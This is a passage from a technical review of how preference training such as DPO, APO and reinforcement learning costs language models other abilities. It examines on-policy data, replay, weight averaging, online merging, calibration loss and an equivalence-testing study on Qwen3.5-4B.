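The measure of alignment, preference accuracy, is a bigger weakness, because a model can score high on it and still write gibberish, as in *ECHO*. Kim and colleagues did not have anyone judge their models' answers. The measure also adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, which favours short answers regardless of quality. Even by this measure, Llama ranked only 56% of the harmlessness pairs correctly after BALIGN, up from 45%.

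### Does it help if the model wrote the answers?

Anthropic's models wrote the answers in HH-RLHF, so the pairs are off-policy for Llama and Qwen. Two studies of reinforcement learning suggest that models forget less when they learn from their own answers.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either SFT on answers from outside sources or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. Scores on six older benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, hardly changed with GRPO, whereas with SFT they fell substantially as the model got better at the new task.

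The proposed reason is that training a model on its own correct answers keeps it close to where it started. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 30% of the time, by trial and error 30% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. Training it on its own correct answers leads to a 50:50 split between the two methods, while training it to imitate a teacher who always uses algebra makes it always use algebra too. Both resulting models are always right, but the KL divergence from the reference model is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning finds the always-correct model with the smallest divergence.

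They tested the idea on a small network that classified digits as odd or even and also recognised clothing. Training it further on digits made it forget clothing, and the KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For the language models the figure was 71%. The training data mattered more than the algorithm. When they trained the small network with SFT on the correct labels closest to its original predictions, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning.

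Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a similar comparison on four Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on one of three tasks and measured the average drop across the other two tasks, MATH and two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B. REINFORCE is an older, simpler form of reinforcement learning. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the drop elsewhere, where a negative drop is an improvement.

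| Trained task | Training | Llama-3.1-8B: gain | Llama-3.1-8B: drop | Qwen2.5-7B: gain | Qwen2.5-7B: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| | REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| | REINFORCE | 8.6 | −0.1 | 6.4 | −0.6 |
| | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
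| | REINFORCE | 7.5 | −0.8 | 11.9 | −0.1 |
| | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. The most likely cause is therefore the use of fresh answers.

However, the model had to generate new answers during training. When the starting model generated all the SFT data in advance, forgetting was still severe. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the 70B model's answers. Qwen models that generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data forgot little or nothing.

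These results also weaken the evidence linking KL divergence to the loss of other abilities. In that 1B example, training on the model's own answers led to a smaller divergence but a larger drop. Across all the runs that Chen and colleagues measured, the correlation between the two was only 0.52.

### How far this applies to preference pairs

Neither study compares on-policy with off-policy preference pairs, but Shenfeld and colleagues come close on the chemistry task. They also tested SimPO, using the SFT answers as chosen and an outside model's wrong answers as rejected. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training on the model's own correct answers, with no rejected answers, caused as little forgetting as GRPO.

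This shows that adding rejected answers to off-policy data doesn't prevent forgetting. The experiment didn't test whether on-policy pairs would, because no SimPO run used the model's own answers. It also covered only one task and one small model, and its learning rates were at least ten times the highest that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO on Llama.

*CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs of its own answers and then on off-policy pairs from another model, aya-3B, with everything else unchanged. Training on its own pairs beat the baseline in 10 of 14 settings. With aya-3B's pairs, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, but there was no catastrophic forgetting. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models, describes DPO on off-policy pairs as much more robust than SFT, which quickly eroded general abilities even with general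 data mixed in.

So the large contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning probably overstates what a developer would gain by switching to on-policy pairs, because DPO already has a restraint on drift from the starting model that SFT lacks. Most "on-policy" DPO datasets also contain answers that the starting model wrote once, before training, an approach that failed in *Retaining by Doing*. In earlier cases, DPO on a model's own answers sometimes lowered GSM8K scores or refusal rates. Generating new pairs during training is a more promising fix, but none of these studies tests it with DPO.

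*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compares two ways of training a model without preference pairs. A model that imitated answers written by a teacher version of itself forgot more than one that wrote its own answers and learned from the same kind of teacher. Training on another model's answers apparently causes more forgetting even when the two models are very similar.

### Rejected answers that are correct

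On-policy pairs can also do direct damage if nobody checks that the rejected answers are wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara (*Style-Debiased DPO*, 2026) first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 8,819 facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for, by continuing its pretraining on text about them. They then made preference pairs with the correct answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In 85% of the pairs, the model's answer was also correct and differed only in style. DPO made those correct answers less likely, and accuracy on the facts fell from 88.5% to 73.8%.

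Their remedy reverses the preference in such pairs and weights them so that the push towards one style cancels out. If a third of the rejected answers are wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of 0.5, so that two reversed pairs balance one ordinary pair. This raised accuracy on the changing facts to 98.2%. The pairs covered these facts directly, so DPO's damage here was to the knowledge being trained rather than to another ability.

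### Mixing in general preference pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara also replayed general preference data to protect other abilities. In a second experiment, they taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 articles. The preference stage combined 52,582 pairs about the articles with 43,835 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF, so nearly half of the pairs were general.

The average over six general benchmarks fell by 7.1 points, 6.3 from continued pretraining and only 0.8 from the preference stage. The other preference losses Yamamoto and Kawahara tried, including plain DPO, had similarly small effects, so the reversed pairs don't explain why the drop at this stage was small. They credit replay with part of the stability but don't measure how much it contributed. In the experiment on changing facts, the same number of replayed pairs made up only about 10% of the data, and the reported drop was 1.3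 points. Other settings also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to replay.

Another reason to doubt that these pairs are protective is that Llama lost 5.35 points in Kim and colleagues' full-data run after training on what is almost certainly the same data. That helpfulness set comes from the same source and also has exactly 43,835 pairs. Yamamoto and Kawahara made one pass over the data instead of three, with a tenth of the learning rate, and this gentler training explains the small loss at least as well as replay does. Their model had also just lost 6.3 points, so it may have had less left to lose.

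The OGPSA experiments are better evidence that replay protects other abilities, because they included runs with and without general pairs. On Llama, however, replay also cancelled the safety gain.

### Preferences from one subject, tested on another

Preference data usually covers some subjects much better than others. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on preferences from one subject and tested them on another. GPT-5-nano compared the models' answers with human-written ones.

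Focusing on the gap between results on Reddit posts and news articles can be misleading. After SFT on summaries of Reddit posts, Llama won 59.6% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36.1% on news articles. DPO on Reddit preferences raised these win rates to 89.9% and 58.1%. The gap grew from 23.5 to 31.8 points even though the news summaries got much better.

The researchers trained models on preferences from a forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The gaps in this part of the results are small, but they include a real loss. The table shows OLMo's win rates on the cooking questions.

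| SFT data | After SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 64.4 | 57.5 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| Both subjects | 66.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Cooking | 66.7 | 58.2 | 65.5 | 63.5 |

DPO lowered OLMo's cooking score by 7 to 9 points and did not improve its engineering answers. PPO and GRPO, which train on newly generated answers, caused smaller losses in every row, though only slightly smaller in the first. On Llama, DPO changed the cooking score by less than 2 points in each case. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that helpfulness transfers well between subjects, which fits the Llama results but not the OLMo results.

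They also tried making preference pairs for the new subject without human labels. For news, Llama-3.3-70B wrote the chosen summaries, and the original human summaries served as the rejected ones. The Llama model trained on this data with SFT and then DPO reached a 78.5% win rate on news, and a tenth of the data gave almost the same result. But its summaries of any one article became nearly identical. Their diversity score was 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.23 after ordinary DPO (0 means that all the summaries have the same meaning).

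## Averaging weights to recover lost abilities: OpenLLaMA-3B and SmolLM3

A developer can also repair a model after preference training by averaging its weights with those of an earlier copy, which requires no new data or further training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, the 2023 paper that tested replay of pretraining text, Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other remedies and found that it gave nearly the best balance between reward and older abilities. In 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, used averaging to restore SmolLM3's long-context ability before release.

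### What OpenLLaMA-3B lost as its reward rose

Lin and colleagues first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained it by rejection sampling on HH-RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and they trained the model on those answers. The baseline was the model just before these rounds, so the comparison leaves out any losses from fine-tuning on ShareGPT.

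As the reward rose, scores for French-to-English translation and reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) kept falling. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell too. The commonsense tests are multiple-choice, while the others need a written answer. The conflicting results from OpenAI and Anthropic were also divided between these two types of test. A developer who checked only multiple-choice tests early in the run would have seen an improvement.

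### The other remedies

| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep a copy from earlier in the run | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Weight penalty | Penalise the distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.04 to 1 (absolute distance), 0.01 to 0.1 (squared distance) |
| Low-rank adapters (LoRA) | Train small added matrices instead of all the weights | Ranks 16 to 512 |
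| Distillation | Penalise changes in the model's output probabilities | 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| Replay | Mix in pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the alignment data |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Penalise drift from the starting model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

Every remedy preserved some ability but lowered reward somewhat. At a given level of reward, averaging weights preserved more ability than nearly all the other methods. Lin and colleagues plot the results without listing the scores, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

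Adapters worked only if they let the model change enough to learn. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions a weight matrix can move in. Adapters on only the feed-forward layers did not reach a reasonable reward at any rank below 512, but rank 16 was enough when they also covered the attention layers.

Replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The largest run replayed just 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens (about 0.13%, not the 0.01% stated in the paper's main text), and Lin and colleagues suspect that this sample barely covered some abilities.

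The KL penalty did poorly, as it had for InstructGPT. A larger coefficient reduced the loss of abilities, but averaging weights preserved much more ability at the same reward. With coefficients below 0.05, PPO collapsed before it reached its best reward.

### Points on a line between two models

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before preference training and $\theta$ the weights after it. The averaged model has weights

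$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60, then $\alpha = 0.2$ sets it to 0.52. The result is a single model of the usual size and speed. Each value of $\alpha$ gives a different balance of ability and reward, and plotting one against the other traces a curve from the old model to the new one.

If scores changed in proportion to the weights, this curve would be a straight line, and recovering half of the lost ability would mean giving up half of the reward gain. The curve would bulge outwards instead if, for example, translation were best at $\theta_0$, reward were best at $\theta$, and each score fell with the square of the distance from its best point. If training then raised reward by 10 points and lowered translation by 10 points, the model halfway between would lose only 2.5 points of translation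 and keep 7.5 points of the reward gain.

Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which reduced the losses in their experiments without lowering the reward. By their formula, this setting keeps only a fifth of the change from preference training, and it would be surprising if that preserved the whole gain in reward. In the experiments, they may have used $\alpha$ as the weight on the model from before preference training, so 0.8 is also worth trying.

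### Why an average can beat both ends

The bowl-shaped curves explain a good compromise but not a merged model that beats both of its parents. Lin and colleagues explain such cases by the variety of features the two models use. In their theory, a classifier combines $n$ weak clues, each of which misleads it with probability $p$. Two models for similar tasks share $n_o$ of their clues. The accuracy of each model alone, and of their average, is

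$$F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad F_p\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

where $F_p$ is an increasing function. Setting the two expressions equal shows that the average is as accurate as a single model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ clues. With 10 clues per model, that is 20 if they share none, about 13 if they share five and 10 if they share all of them. Different clues are less likely to mislead the model at the same time. If the tasks have nothing in common, the theory predicts that averaging neither helps nor harms.

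Lin and colleagues then argue that averaging the early layers of a language model should help most, because every task relies on what those layers do, such as representing words. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, keeping the other two as they were after preference training. Averaging layers 1 to 8 raised both the reward and the scores on older tasks. They found the same pattern with DPO and PPO.

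The theory fits this setting loosely. One model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so they probably share most of their features, in which case the predicted gain is small. The theory also includes no trade-off, but averaging the whole model usually produced one. The layer experiment is good evidence for treating layers differently, but preference training might simply have disturbed the early layers in ways that did not increase the reward.

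### A ratio for each block

An improved method, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), gives each of the three blocks its own averaging ratio. The developer fixes the mean of the ratios, and HMA then searches for the combination with the highest reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it collects about 2,000 high-reward answers from the preference-trained model and picks the ratios that make those answers most probable. It fits only three numbers and needs no data from the older tasks. Results were slightly worse with six or nine blocks, probably because the ratios began to overfit to the reward.

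Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two public 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Commonsense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

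Every score rose slightly. The larger gain in win rate amounts to about ten of 805 questions, which could be chance. The comparison omits the models from before DPO, so it does not show what share of the lost ability came back. It also omits plain averaging, but in a separate test with a public preference model as the judge, HMA did better than plain averaging on Zephyr-7B-β.

### How Hugging Face trained SmolLM3

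SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), it went through these stages after its main pretraining:

1. Training on 100 billion tokens, which extended the length of text it could handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. A method called YaRN stretches this to 128,000 when the model is in use.
2. "Reasoning mid-training" on 140 billion tokens of worked reasoning.
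3. SFT on a mixture of ordinary answers and answers with reasoning.
4. Preference training with anchored preference optimisation (APO).

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed APO to account for the fact that a preference label shows which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one is good. They estimate that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, so making those answers more probable could make Llama worse.

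APO therefore comes in versions for different situations. APO-down suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones, and it pushes the chosen answer's probability down while widening the gap to the rejected one. APO-zero suits a model that has something to learn from the chosen answers. Its loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(\beta d_w) + \sigma(\beta d_l)$$

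where $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities since training began. Unlike DPO's loss, it does not depend on the margin alone. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is −0.124 if the chosen answer rises by 1 and the rejected one falls by 4, but −0.118 if they fall by 2 and 7, although the margin is 5 in both cases. Training therefore slightly favours the first.

The bigger difference is when each loss stops pushing. APO-zero weights the push on each answer by $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is $\beta d_w$ for the chosen answer and $\beta d_l$ for the rejected one. Suppose the rejected answer has fallen by 40 and the chosen one has not moved. DPO then pushes on both with a weight of only 0.018. APO-zero pushes the rejected answer down with the same small weight, but it still pushes the chosen one up with a weight of 0.25. This helps against likelihood displacement, though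 not if the chosen answer has already fallen a long way, because its weight then shrinks too.

According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), SmolLM3 used APO-zero and gained 15 to 20 points on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. The preference pairs were off-policy. For pairs with reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The other pairs came from Tulu 3, a public preference dataset.

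### The loss on long texts and the merge that repaired it

After APO, SmolLM3 improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several languages, but it did worse on RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining facts in very long texts. Hugging Face traced the decline to the reasoning mid-training, two stages before APO. The preference data may have added to it, because the team capped the examples at 24,000 tokens, which gave the model no practice with longer texts at that stage.

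To repair the loss, the team first averaged the checkpoints from the APO run into one model, known as a soup. They then took a weighted average of the soup (90%) and a mid-training checkpoint that was still good at long texts (10%). The resulting model matched the base model's RULER score on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Hugging Face released this version.

According to the team's diagnosis, much of this loss was not a side effect of preference training. Averaging can restore only abilities that the older copy had, so the copy from just before APO, the natural choice in Lin and colleagues' setup, might have been of little use here. The team had to go back to a checkpoint from before the ability was lost, which a developer who keeps only the latest weights would not have.

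### Merging at every training step

Averaging once at the end can also cost much of what preference training achieved. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, ran DPO on UltraFeedback and compared a single merge at the end with merging during training. In their best method, OnDARE, each step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{F}(\Delta\theta_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{F}(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

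Here $\Delta\theta_t$ is the ordinary update, $\theta_{\text{base}}$ is the pretrained model, and $\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ is the change SFT made. The operator $\mathcal{F}$ keeps a random subset of the entries and sets the rest to zero. Each step adds a little of the SFT direction to the preference update. In the table, the benchmark average covers seven categories, including mathematics, coding and reading.

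| Model | Training | Benchmark average | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | Before | 41.8 | 4.37 | 3.99 |
| | DPO | 41.8 | 4.59 | 4.79 |
| | DPO, one merge | 42.0 | 4.56 | 3.83 |
| | DPO, OnDARE | 42.3 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Before | 57.3 | 6.97 | 10.71 |
| | DPO | 58.4 | 7.18 | 11.66 |
| | DPO, one merge | 58.2 | 6.90 | 10.01 |
| | DPO, OnDARE | 59.5 | 7.30 | 11.94 |
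| Llama-3-8B | Before | 57.7 | 7.97 | 22.92 |
| | DPO | 58.0 | 8.04 | 24.10 |
| | DPO, one merge | 56.8 | 8.15 | 24.12 |
| | DPO, OnDARE | 59.3 | 8.23 | 25.67 |

On both Qwen models, one merge erased the entire AlpacaEval gain. On Llama, the merged model's benchmark average was lower than that of either model it was made from. OnDARE improved every column of the results table, but plain DPO had not lowered the average, so there was little lost ability to recover. About 70% of OnDARE's advantage over DPO on Llama's benchmarks came from one category, code-switching (unwanted changes of language in the middle of an answer).

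Merging may not explain all of the improvement. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.0000005, which over 1,000 steps adds at most 0.05% of the SFT change. Randomly dropping most of each update could matter more, and training stayed stable even when Lu and colleagues kept only one number in 2,000. But an older method that drops updates without merging did worse on all three models' chat tests, so dropping updates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

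Lu and colleagues also tried merging at intervals of 5 to 200 steps instead of at every step. MT-Bench scores fell markedly as the interval grew, while the benchmark average fell less, so frequent merging seems to matter mainly for keeping the preference gain. The method needs memory for an extra set of weights.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

Accuracy scores miss another kind of loss. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

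$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 95% confidence and gets half of them right, and answers the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.27$.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared pretrained models with the chat versions that their developers released. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma 3 models rose from around 40% to over 90%, while accuracy changed little. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it does not isolate the effect of preference pairs.

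They then averaged the two versions. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy and ECE measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Share of chat model | Accuracy | ECE | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| | 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
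| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 43.6 | 0.06 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.15 | 51.4 | 28.7 |
| | 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.28 | 56.8 | 35.8 |
| | 1 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 71.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 32.7 | 0.06 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| | 0.5 | 36.5 | 0.05 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| | 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| | 1 | 37.7 | 0.19 | 73.0 | 19.9 |

With their weights averaged halfway between the two versions, Gemma and Qwen were each more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either parent and had at most about half the chat model's calibration error. A common alternative, temperature scaling, divides a model's logits by one constant to make it less confident. This can correct the calibration error, but it cannot improve accuracy because it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. *EpiCaR*, a 2026 paper on training models to be better calibrated, uses the same averaging as a baseline.

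Hu and colleagues attribute the effect to the shape of the loss. The loss often stays low along the straight line between a model's weights and those of its fine-tuned copy. They suggest that post-training pushes the model into a narrow valley where it is overconfident, and that averaging moves it back towards a broader one. They acknowledge that they have no formal theory of why the averaged model can be more accurate than both of the models it combines.

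The even split they suggest as a default lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, by 30 points for Gemma, 20 for Qwen and 49 for Llama. Even a 10% share of the base model lowered Llama's score by 34 points, though it lowered Gemma's by only one.

A 10% share also cut the score on ToxiGen, a test involving hateful text, from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen. Part of the drop may come from answer format. Gemma's base model and the three merges closest to it all scored exactly 43.2, which suggests that they gave the same response to nearly every item. Qwen's merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below its base model on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is never less safe than the base model, which is already public.

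### Choosing the ratio and the partner

Trying a new ratio takes so little compute that a developer can easily pick one that suits a particular benchmark. Lin and colleagues tested AdaMerging, an older method that fits a separate ratio for each layer to data from one task. When they fitted the ratios to reading comprehension, the model did poorly on commonsense. A developer should choose the ratio on one group of tests and check it on another, including tests of what preference training was meant to improve. In the safety experiments with gradient projection, averaging restored most of Llama's general ability but removed more than half of its gain in resistance to jailbreaks.

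Averaging also requires two models with a common ancestor, because models trained separately can have their units in different orders throughout. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies its input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero and multiplies by a second weight. The network's output is the sum of the two units. If the first unit's weights are both 1 and the second's are both −1, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the units gives another network that does the same thing, but averaging the two networks sets every weight to zero, so the output is always zero. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its units in the original order.

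Where no suitable model is available for averaging, a developer can use on-policy distillation. The damaged model writes answers and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to each token in them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Qwen3-8B lost much of its IFEval score after fine-tuning on a company's internal data, and how distillation restored it with little compute. The teacher and student don't need to share a base model, but in the standard version both must divide text into the same tokens.

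## A pre-registered study of three structured tasks on Qwen3.5-4B

Many of the results so far come from one training run per setting, and several depend on how a benchmark scores the form of an answer. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, addressed both problems on a small scale by training Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preference pairs about company filings and testing it on three tasks with fixed output formats. The model kept its accuracy on one task, got slightly worse at another, and dropped from 94% to 64% accuracy on the third.

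Yuan pre-registered the study by writing down the tests and what each outcome would mean before running the experiment. The plan dates from June 2026, but Yuan did not publish it until October, so nobody else can confirm the dates. Two of the eight runs repeat pilot runs that Yuan had already seen, but leaving them out does not change the conclusions.

### The training and the tasks

Yuan first fine-tuned the model on 862 examples that GPT-4o-mini had written about the reports US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. This SFT model served as the reference model and as the baseline for every comparison. Preference training then changed small low-rank adapters in 8 of the model's 32 layers, about 0.03% of its weights. Each run made about 2.6 passes over 549 preference pairs of two kinds:

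- In 378 style pairs, the chosen answer is an analysis of about 200 words. The rejected answer is about half as long, and GPT-4o-mini had stripped out its numbers, dates and section references.
- In 171 tool pairs, both answers are short commands to a piece of software. The rejected one names the wrong tool but is otherwise identical.

The style pairs therefore reward factual detail as well as length. To stop the model from fitting them through length alone, Yuan averaged log-probabilities over each answer's tokens. The loss is the DPO loss on these averages plus an SFT retention term weighted by 0.5. Yuan reports the scaled margin, $\beta(\bar d_w - \bar d_l)$, where $\bar d_w$ and $\bar d_l$ are the average changes in log-probability per token for the chosen and rejected answers. With $\beta = 0.5$, a scaled margin of 7 means that the two averages differ by 14.

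Each test has 160 items.

| Task | What the model must write | Preference pairs on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A company's stock symbol (ticker), a section and a filing date, in JSON | None |
| JSON tool calls | The right tool and its arguments, in JSON | 171 |
| Routing | One of five labels for the type of question, such as `COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE` | None |

JSON is a strict text format that programs can read. The preference pairs covered tool calls, so strictly speaking, only a loss on extraction or routing would be collateral degradation.

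### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

When the change in an ability's score is not statistically significant, the difference may be too small to matter, or the measurements may have been too few or too noisy to detect one that does. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* why it is a mistake to conclude from such a result that the ability survived, as researchers often do.

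Suppose three training runs change a score by −9, −3 and 0 points. The average is −4, and a t-test gives $p = 0.27$, so the loss is not statistically significant. But the 90% confidence interval runs from −11.7 to +3.7, so these runs don't rule out an average loss of 10 points.

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter, and asks whether the data rule it out. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The researcher first chooses a bound $\delta$, the smallest change that would matter. One test then tries to reject a true change of $-\delta$ or worse, and the other tries to reject a true change of $+\delta$ or more. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas:

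$$t_L = \frac{\bar\Delta + \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar\Delta - \delta}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change over $n$ runs and $s$ is its standard deviation. With eight runs, $t_L$ must be above 1.895 and $t_U$ below −1.895. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

Two methods can differ very little on average and still fail an equivalence test. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model over eight seeds and found an average difference of only 0.30 points on one task, but the interval of −2.04 to +2.64 was too wide to show equivalence within 2 points.

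### The test at plus or minus 5 points

Yuan chose a bound of 5 points, or 8 of the 160 items. To pass, a task needed two intervals within that bound, one accounting for variation between training runs and the other for variation between test items. At least seven of the eight runs also had to end within 5 points of the baseline.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval, runs | 90% interval, items | Runs within 5 points |
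|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

On extraction, the changes in the eight runs have a standard deviation of 2.28, so $s/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.81. That gives $t_L = 4.45/0.81 = 5.5$ and $t_U = -5.55/0.81 = -6.9$. Both are well past the threshold, and the interval for items is also within the bound, so extraction passes. Over all eight runs, though, the model got 22 answers wrong that the baseline had right, and 15 right that the baseline had wrong.

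Tool calls fail because the interval for items reaches −5.31. They would pass if only the variation between runs mattered, since $t_L$ is 2.7. Both intervals exclude zero, so the loss is real, but it might be too small to matter. The runs lost 45 answers in total, 28 of them on the same five items. Another set of 160 items might contain more or fewer like these.

Failing the test means only that the study could not rule out a true loss of more than 5 points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed, based on how often two models disagree. At the disagreement rate seen on tool calls, about 90 items would usually be enough to show equivalence within 5 points if there were no true difference. If the true loss were 3.5 points, just 1.5 points below the limit, a single run would need about 1,000 items. Averaging over several runs reduces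 that number.

The verdict on tool calls also depends on the bound, which Yuan chose by judgement. Tool calls would have passed with a bound of 6 points, while routing would have failed with any bound below about 35 points. Stating the bound in advance at least prevents a researcher from choosing one that gives a convenient answer. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no declared bound in any of them.

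Of the 45 lost tool calls, 35 had the right tool but the wrong ticker. Seven had the wrong tool, the mistake the preference pairs trained against, and six of those came from one run. The rejected answers in the tool pairs contained the right arguments after the wrong tool name, so training penalized correct tickers along with incorrect tools. This may have contributed to the ticker errors, but Yuan did not test it.

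### A collapse that came from the scoring

In a pilot run, extraction seemed to collapse halfway through training. The expected answer for a section was "Item 1", but the model had started writing "1", and the scoring program counted this as wrong. Yuan wrote a rule that compares only the section's number and letter, and finalized it before the main study.

At the same checkpoint in the main study, average accuracy was 61.6% with strict matching and 98.8% with the new rule. In one run, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were section names written in a different form. At the end of training, the model still used such forms in about 9% of its answers, so the final score would have been about 88% with strict matching instead of 97%.

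Other benchmarks have the same problem. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of clinical policy, reports that it had rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key said "entire_limb". Singh changed only the rule for finding the final answer in a model's text, and the model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

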